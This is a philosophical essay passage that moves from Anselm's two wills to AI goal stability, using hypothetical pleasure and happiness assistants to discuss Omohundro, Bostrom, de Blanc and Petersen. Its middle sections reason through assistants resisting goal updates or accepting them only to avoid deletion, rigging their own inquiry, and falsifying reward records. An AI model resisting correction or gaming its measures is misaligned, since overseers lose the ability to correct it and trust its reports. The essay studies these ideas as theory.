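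### Trade-off, constraint and unranked ends

An agent could combine the two goals in several ways. Suppose Ruth has promised to sing at a friend's wedding, which would give her 5 points of happiness, and then gets an offer to go on tour that weekend, which would give her 9.

If Ruth trades justice off against happiness, breaking a promise lowers an option's value by some amount, say 6 points. The tour is then worth 9 − 6 = 3, so she goes to the wedding. But if the tour would give her 12 points of happiness, it is worth 12 − 6 = 6, so she takes the tour and breaks her promise. A larger penalty would only raise the amount of happiness it takes for her to break it.

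If she treats justice as a constraint, she first rules out every option that breaks a promise, then chooses whichever remaining option makes her happiest. She goes to the wedding whether the tour is worth 12 points or 1,200, and her happiness decides only whether she takes the train or drives. Once she has met the constraint, she can pursue her happiness freely, whereas if she gave justice lexical priority, she would always look for a little more justice before considering her happiness at all. If every option breaks some promise, the constraint rules them all out and can't help her choose.

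If the two goals are unranked, she can still reject an option that is worse in both respects, such as breaking her promise and spending the weekend unhappily at home. But her goals give her no basis for choosing between keeping the promise and going on tour.

The difference matters when the agent discovers a greater happiness. An agent that trades justice off against happiness may stop being just once it learns how much happiness it could gain. An agent that treats justice as a constraint will act as before, though it will know that it is giving up more. If the agent doesn't rank the two goals, the discovery may leave the choice as unsettled as it was.

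A pure trade-off fits Anselm's view worst, because he never suggests that a large enough advantage would make it right to abandon justice. His remark that justice cuts off the excess of the will for happiness fits a constraint. But the angel must be able to break this constraint and must keep it for the sake of justice, because a limit the angel could not cross would leave it no more just than the angel with only one will. Anselm's refusal to say why the devil followed one will rather than the other fits two ends that no stronger want ranks.

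Anselm can hold both of the last two views, because a constraint on what the angel *ought* to choose doesn't require a single order among the wants that *move* it. When happiness and justice conflict, an angel with both wills can know exactly what it should do and still have no single ordering of its wants that determines whether it will.

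## Would an artificial agent keep such a goal as it learned more?

Anselm's angel cannot lose its will for happiness, because God made that will part of its nature. Nothing comparable guarantees that a computer program that can rewrite itself will keep its final goal. Since the late 2000s, researchers concerned about powerful artificial intelligence have debated whether such a program would keep that goal as it learned more. Their examples are often deliberately silly, such as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but the arguments also apply to happiness.

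To set aside whether a machine can be happy, suppose Ruth has two software assistants that can change their own programs. The pleasure assistant's goal is defined by a measure. It scores each of her evenings from 0 to 10 for pleasantness and aims for the highest possible total. The happiness assistant's goal is defined by a description, so it aims at whatever Ruth's happiness turns out to be.

### Why a capable agent would protect its goal

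In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro points out that a change to an agent's software affects everything it does afterwards. A better search method will help the agent for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goal will make it act badly, by its current standards, for just as long. His example is a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to adopt the goal of burning books. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that a robot built to win at chess would resist a change that made it want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

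The argument depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the change. Suppose an engineer offers the pleasure assistant an update that would make it care about how rich and worthwhile Ruth's life is. The updated assistant would steer her from the choir to teaching and approve of the change. But the present assistant has to decide, and by its measure, moving her to teaching would lower her total over 1,000 evenings from 7,000 to 6,000.

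An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls this motive "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will*. The agent has no such reason to keep its means, which it will revise whenever it learns something useful.

Both writers allow exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or delete a part of its goal that takes a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Omohundro adds that a defeated system may accept a partial change to its goal to avoid being destroyed. If Ruth would delete the pleasure assistant for refusing the update, and her evenings without it would average 5, it should accept the update, since 6,000 is more than 5,000. In each of these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change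 serves the goal it already has. Most agents therefore have a strong reason to protect their goals, but other considerations can outweigh it.

### Intelligence does not have to improve the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. If he is right, even a very intelligent assistant need not see that a rich life is better than a pleasant one and change its goal for that reason.

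Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone would support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. He also allows that some goals may be irrational. Parfit's example of an irrational attitude is that of a man who cares about all his pleasures and pains except those of any future Tuesday. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner.

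The example supports Bostrom less than it seems to. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, borrows a version from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. She is bad at achieving her goals because they effectively change twice a week. The pleasure assistant doesn't have this problem, because its goal, though narrow, is the same every day.

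The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible for an intelligent agent, so we can't infer from it which goals are likely. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes it from a stronger form, on which an intelligent agent with a strange goal is no harder to create than the goal is to compute. He asks us to imagine that aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, so they can do the reasoning that a machine with that goal would need. This is good evidence that the reasoning does not depend on having the goal, but weaker evidence about which goals training would produce.

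### What each assistant would protect

The pleasure assistant would treat a "higher" happiness that scores lower as a worse result. It might understand Mill's *Utilitarianism* better than any human scholar and predict exactly which pleasures experienced judges would prefer, but it would use this knowledge only to find more pleasant evenings for Ruth. It wouldn't give up anything to learn what happiness really is, because the answer could not change its plans.

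The happiness assistant should be willing to give up some expected happiness to learn whether happiness is pleasure or understanding. Suppose it faces the earlier choice between the comfortable life, which is best if happiness is pleasure, and the scholar's life, which is best if happiness is understanding. It gives pleasure a probability of 0.8, so if it has to choose now, it should take the comfortable life, which has an expected score of 8.4. If it can find out first, it has a 0.8 chance of choosing a life that scores 10 and a 0.2 chance of choosing one that scores 9, for an expected score of 9.8. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.4 points to find out.

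This holds without an agreed exchange rate between the two hypotheses. If a point of understanding is worth k points of pleasure, finding out is worth 1.4k or 4.8 points, whichever is smaller, which is positive for any positive k.

These two assistants would therefore protect their goals in opposite ways. Suppose an engineer offers to lock their scoring rules permanently. The pleasure assistant should accept, since the lock prevents changes that would lower its total. The happiness assistant should refuse, because the lock would make it pursue its present guess about happiness instead of happiness itself. If the engineer instead offers to revise their scoring rules whenever someone makes a real discovery about happiness, the pleasure assistant should refuse and the happiness assistant should accept. Both would resist an update that made them want Ruth to be famous.

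Bostrom recognises something like this in people. He suggests that we often let our goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are, and that we obviously want to be able to change our beliefs about them. He contrasts this with willingly changing the goals themselves, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Elsewhere, he imagines an agent whose goal is to realise whatever values are described in a sealed envelope. Petersen (2020) reports in *Machines learning values* that Bostrom thinks such an agent can learn a great deal about its goal while the goal stays the same.

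Unlike an envelope, happiness may not have definite contents. If Ruth's happiness has no exact balance of enjoyment and understanding, the happiness assistant will not find one, however long it investigates. It would then have to leave some lives unranked or ask Ruth to choose.

A goal fixed by description also gives an agent an opportunity to deceive itself. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, as when someone who cannot reach the grapes decides that she never wanted them. Suppose the happiness assistant could rig its inquiry to always end in certainty that happiness is pleasure. By its present beliefs, the rigged inquiry leads to the comfortable life and is worth only 8.4, against 9.8 for an honest one. But if the assistant rated each plan by the score it would *later* believe it had achieved, it would give the rigged inquiry 10 and the honest one 9.8,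 so it would rig the inquiry. Petersen cites 2016 work by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showing that one standard design for an agent that learns its values has this kind of incentive. They proposed a repair but doubted how generally it would work.

The pleasure assistant faces a simpler temptation, which is to falsify its record of pleasant evenings. Omohundro points out that a chess robot built to maximise the number stored in its win counter can just write in a larger number. If its goal is to win real games, it gains nothing by doing so. Similarly, the assistant's designers must make it care about pleasant evenings and not about the record.

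### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Even a goal defined by a measure can need interpretation, because the agent may later abandon the concepts that the measure uses. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its model of the world no longer contains clearly defined atoms, so it can no longer use its goal to decide which states to prefer. The crisis is that the goal is defined in terms of the agent's old "ontology", or model of what exists, while the agent now plans with a new one.

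His solution has four steps:

1. The agent begins with a value for every state in the old model.
2. It adopts a new model, because the new one is more accurate. Its goal assigns no values to the new states.
3. It builds a map from each new state to the old states that correspond to it. Where the match is uncertain, the map gives a probability to each candidate.
4. It values a new state by averaging the values of the corresponding old states, weighted by those probabilities.

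Most of the difficulty is in the third step. De Blanc looks for two translations between the old model and the new one, one in each direction. Suppose the agent translates its position from the new model into the old one, predicts there what will happen when it moves, and translates the result back. This prediction should be nearly the same as the one the new model gives directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

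He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random translations and improved them step by step until no small change would help. It reached several different answers. In the best answer from ten runs, the ends and the squares next to them matched their old counterparts. The new middle square matched each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The agent's goal stayed the same, with a value of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for every other square.

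That goal was easy to carry over because it concerned a single square with an obvious counterpart. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third square from the left. The same map would give the new fourth square a value of 1 and the new third square about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. The map treats the old third square as "next to the right-hand end". A person who gave the original instruction might have meant either that or "three from the left".

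Happiness raises the same problem. Suppose the pleasure assistant's old model has three kinds of evening for Ruth, and scores an evening alone at 2, one with family at 6 and one with friends at 8. The assistant then discovers a fourth kind, an evening with singers who secretly cannot stand her. It has to match this to one of the old kinds before it can compare it with an evening with family.

| How the assistant matches the new kind of evening | Score | Better choice |
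|---|---|---|
| To "with friends", because the evening feels the same | 8 | The singers |
| To "alone", because nobody there would help her if she were ill | 2 | Her family |
| Half to each | 5 | Her family |

De Blanc's criterion compares what the agent observes and what follows from its actions, so it would take account of both similarities and probably produce some mixture. But the best match for making predictions need not be the best match for what made the old evenings good, and De Blanc does not claim that it is. He calls his method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes.

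Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its senses stay the same even when its theory of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and perceptions are only a stand-in for it. Under this approach, the pleasure assistant would score the smiles its camera records, which would bring back the problem of the win counter.

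The two assistants therefore differ less than it first seemed. After a large enough discovery, the pleasure assistant also has to ask what its goal means. But it looks for the closest counterpart of the quantity it was already maximising, while the happiness assistant can conclude that the quantity it was maximising was never its real goal.

### Must an agent work out what its goal means?

Petersen thinks that most agents would be in the happiness assistant's position, because most goals are vague. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, whether a paperclip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a paperclip counts if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn its final goal.

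Petersen proposes that an agent can correct its final goal by using overall coherence among its beliefs and aims as the standard, as Richardson proposed for human deliberation. The proposal responds to a problem Petersen traces to Hume. To learn is to correct something by a standard. If an agent corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary.

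Petersen also argues that a coherent agent must fit its plans to those of its future selves. Because software can split and copy itself, such an agent will find no sharp line between its future selves and its other successors. It will also see that its designers gave it their goals, just as it gives its successors its own, and that the designers' goals grew out of other people's. An agent that tried to make all these goals cohere would, in his view, be doing something very like ethical reasoning. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically turn out ethical at about 30 per cent, and concedes that the argument would not apply to a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal.

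The first part of the argument is convincing for happiness, which is at least as vague as "paperclip". The step back to the designers is much weaker. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but knowing this gives nobody a reason to adopt reproduction as a final goal. Petersen says in his later paper that reproduction is not our one true goal. The happiness assistant should study its designers' intentions as evidence of what "happiness" means in its instructions. Once it knows, it has no further reason to serve their other aims, or to promote the happiness of Ruth's neighbours beyond what her own happiness requires.

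In *A testable approach to AI value alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, John Matrix (2026) argues that goals such as "promote human flourishing" refer to properties that people have yet to describe fully. Matrix accepts that an agent can have any final goal, but denies that a rational agent can believe whatever it likes about which facts the goal refers to. An agent with a goal like human flourishing therefore has to investigate what flourishing is, and several agents that investigate well may reach similar conclusions.

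His main example does not quite illustrate this. An AI system with the goal of maximising humanity's long-term productivity considers forced labour, then learns that cooperation works better than coercion in the long run and that exploitative societies are unstable. These are facts about the *means* to productivity, and they would be just as useful to a system with an exact measure of output. If they turned out to be false, the system would go back to forced labour. Happiness is a better example for Matrix, because an agent can discover that friendship is part of being happy, which changes what it is trying to bring about.

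The usual reply concerns agents that want something other than happiness. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, from the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a machine that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this machine could know perfectly well what happiness is like and not be moved to pursue it, though many people feel that anything that really knew this could not help choosing happiness. On their account, the machine correctly works out which actions lead to the most cubes, and it isn't making a mistake about what is worth pursuing, because it isn't trying to work that out.

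The same is true of the pleasure assistant when it keeps Ruth in the choir despite good evidence that she would be happier teaching. We could still call its goal a poor one, as Parfit might, but nothing in that goal gives the assistant a reason to care. The happiness assistant *would* be making a mistake if it ignored the same evidence, because it would be failing at its own goal. So the reply does not refute Matrix, whose claim concerns only agents like the happiness assistant. The two sides disagree about which kind of agent people are likely to build. Engineers who want the happiness assistant but train it by rewarding high pleasantness scores could easily end up with the pleasure assistant.

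### Would a capable agent have a single fixed goal?

All these arguments assume that an agent's goal is separate from its beliefs and can stay fixed while they grow. Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, doubts that agents divide so neatly. She agrees that intelligence does not lead every agent to the same goal. But more intelligent agents adopt more realistic models of the world, and goals depend on the models in which agents express them, so she concludes that goals and intelligence are not independent either. She finds the known methods of carrying goals from one model to another, including de Blanc's, unsatisfying. She also thinks that no part of the human brain holds values and stays unchanged while the rest reflects.

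She also shows that a change in an agent's probabilities can be offset by a change in its values, so that it acts exactly as before. This makes it harder to tell whether an agent has kept its goal. For example, the happiness assistant gave the pleasure hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and scored the two lives at 8.4 and 5.0. Another assistant might think the two hypotheses equally likely, but multiply every score under the pleasure hypothesis by 1.6 and every score under the understanding hypothesis by 0.4. Its totals would also be 8.4 and 5.0. If an assistant later switched to recommending the scholar's life, we could not tell from its choices alone whether it had changed its mind about what happiness is or had come to value understanding more.

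*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), another forum essay, argues that a machine which reflects on itself and keeps improving would not stay bound to a crude goal it happened to pick up in training. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it. But it argues that to keep its goal, such a machine would have to translate "paperclip" into each new theory of the world, and go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that this goal was an accident. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would be free of this burden and would tend to win. The essay also appeals to human history, in which an urge to explore the next valley grew into astronomy.

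The argument from competition is doubtful. A machine that wants paperclips can pursue intelligence as a means, as Omohundro predicts, and would then compete almost as well as a machine that wants intelligence for its own sake. The essay's case depends on the overhead of translation, which it does not estimate. One commenter points out that ants do very well without being clever, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few intelligent ones. The essay also acknowledges that a machine with a crude goal might need to win only once, if it could then suppress all its rivals.

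The human evidence is better. People's aims do broaden as they learn, but this supports more than one conclusion. If Bostrom is right that people often do not know exactly what their goals are, some of this broadening is people discovering goals they already had rather than adopting new ones.

An agent might also develop a single goal over time. Petersen proposes giving a machine several simple rewards and letting it blend them into one complex goal, as he thinks evolution did by giving people rewards for eating, sex and caring for their young. His example of blending is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard is better for research and comfort and Columbia is better for culture, so which job comes out ahead depends on how these are weighted, as it did when Ruth compared touring with studying. Petersen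 argues that people agonise over such choices because they think one combination would be better for them, and that this points to a further goal, something like happiness, which the weights are meant to capture. But people might agonise just as much if no set of weights were correct.

### Evidence from language models

Present-day AI agents run on language models, which acquire their dispositions from training on text and feedback rather than from a final goal written as a formula. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tests which values such agents act on, using 4,335 tasks in which values conflict, set in 394 simulated environments. One comparison gave four widely used models the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The same model showed strikingly different priorities in the two forms.

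This is a reason not to infer what a model will pursue from its stated values. It also fits the suspicion that these systems have no single order of wants that holds across situations, although the models may have treated the two formats as different requests. The comparison gives little evidence about whether models reinterpret their goals, because it was between formats, not between a model's priorities before and after it learned something.

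Matrix suggests testing whether more capable models converge on ethical conclusions even without moral training data. That would be hard to do, because the text that teaches a model the word "flourishing" is already full of moral opinion. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says it would count against its thesis if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in their picture of the world.

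A more direct test would give one model the task of making a simulated Ruth happy and another the task of raising her pleasantness scores. Partway through, both would find evidence that her most pleasant evenings were leaving her lonely. If the first model changed its plans and the second did not, each would be treating its goal the way the corresponding assistant does. But the first model might be trying to make Ruth happy because its training rewarded following instructions. Her happiness would then be only a means, and the experiment would have tested how the model interprets a request.
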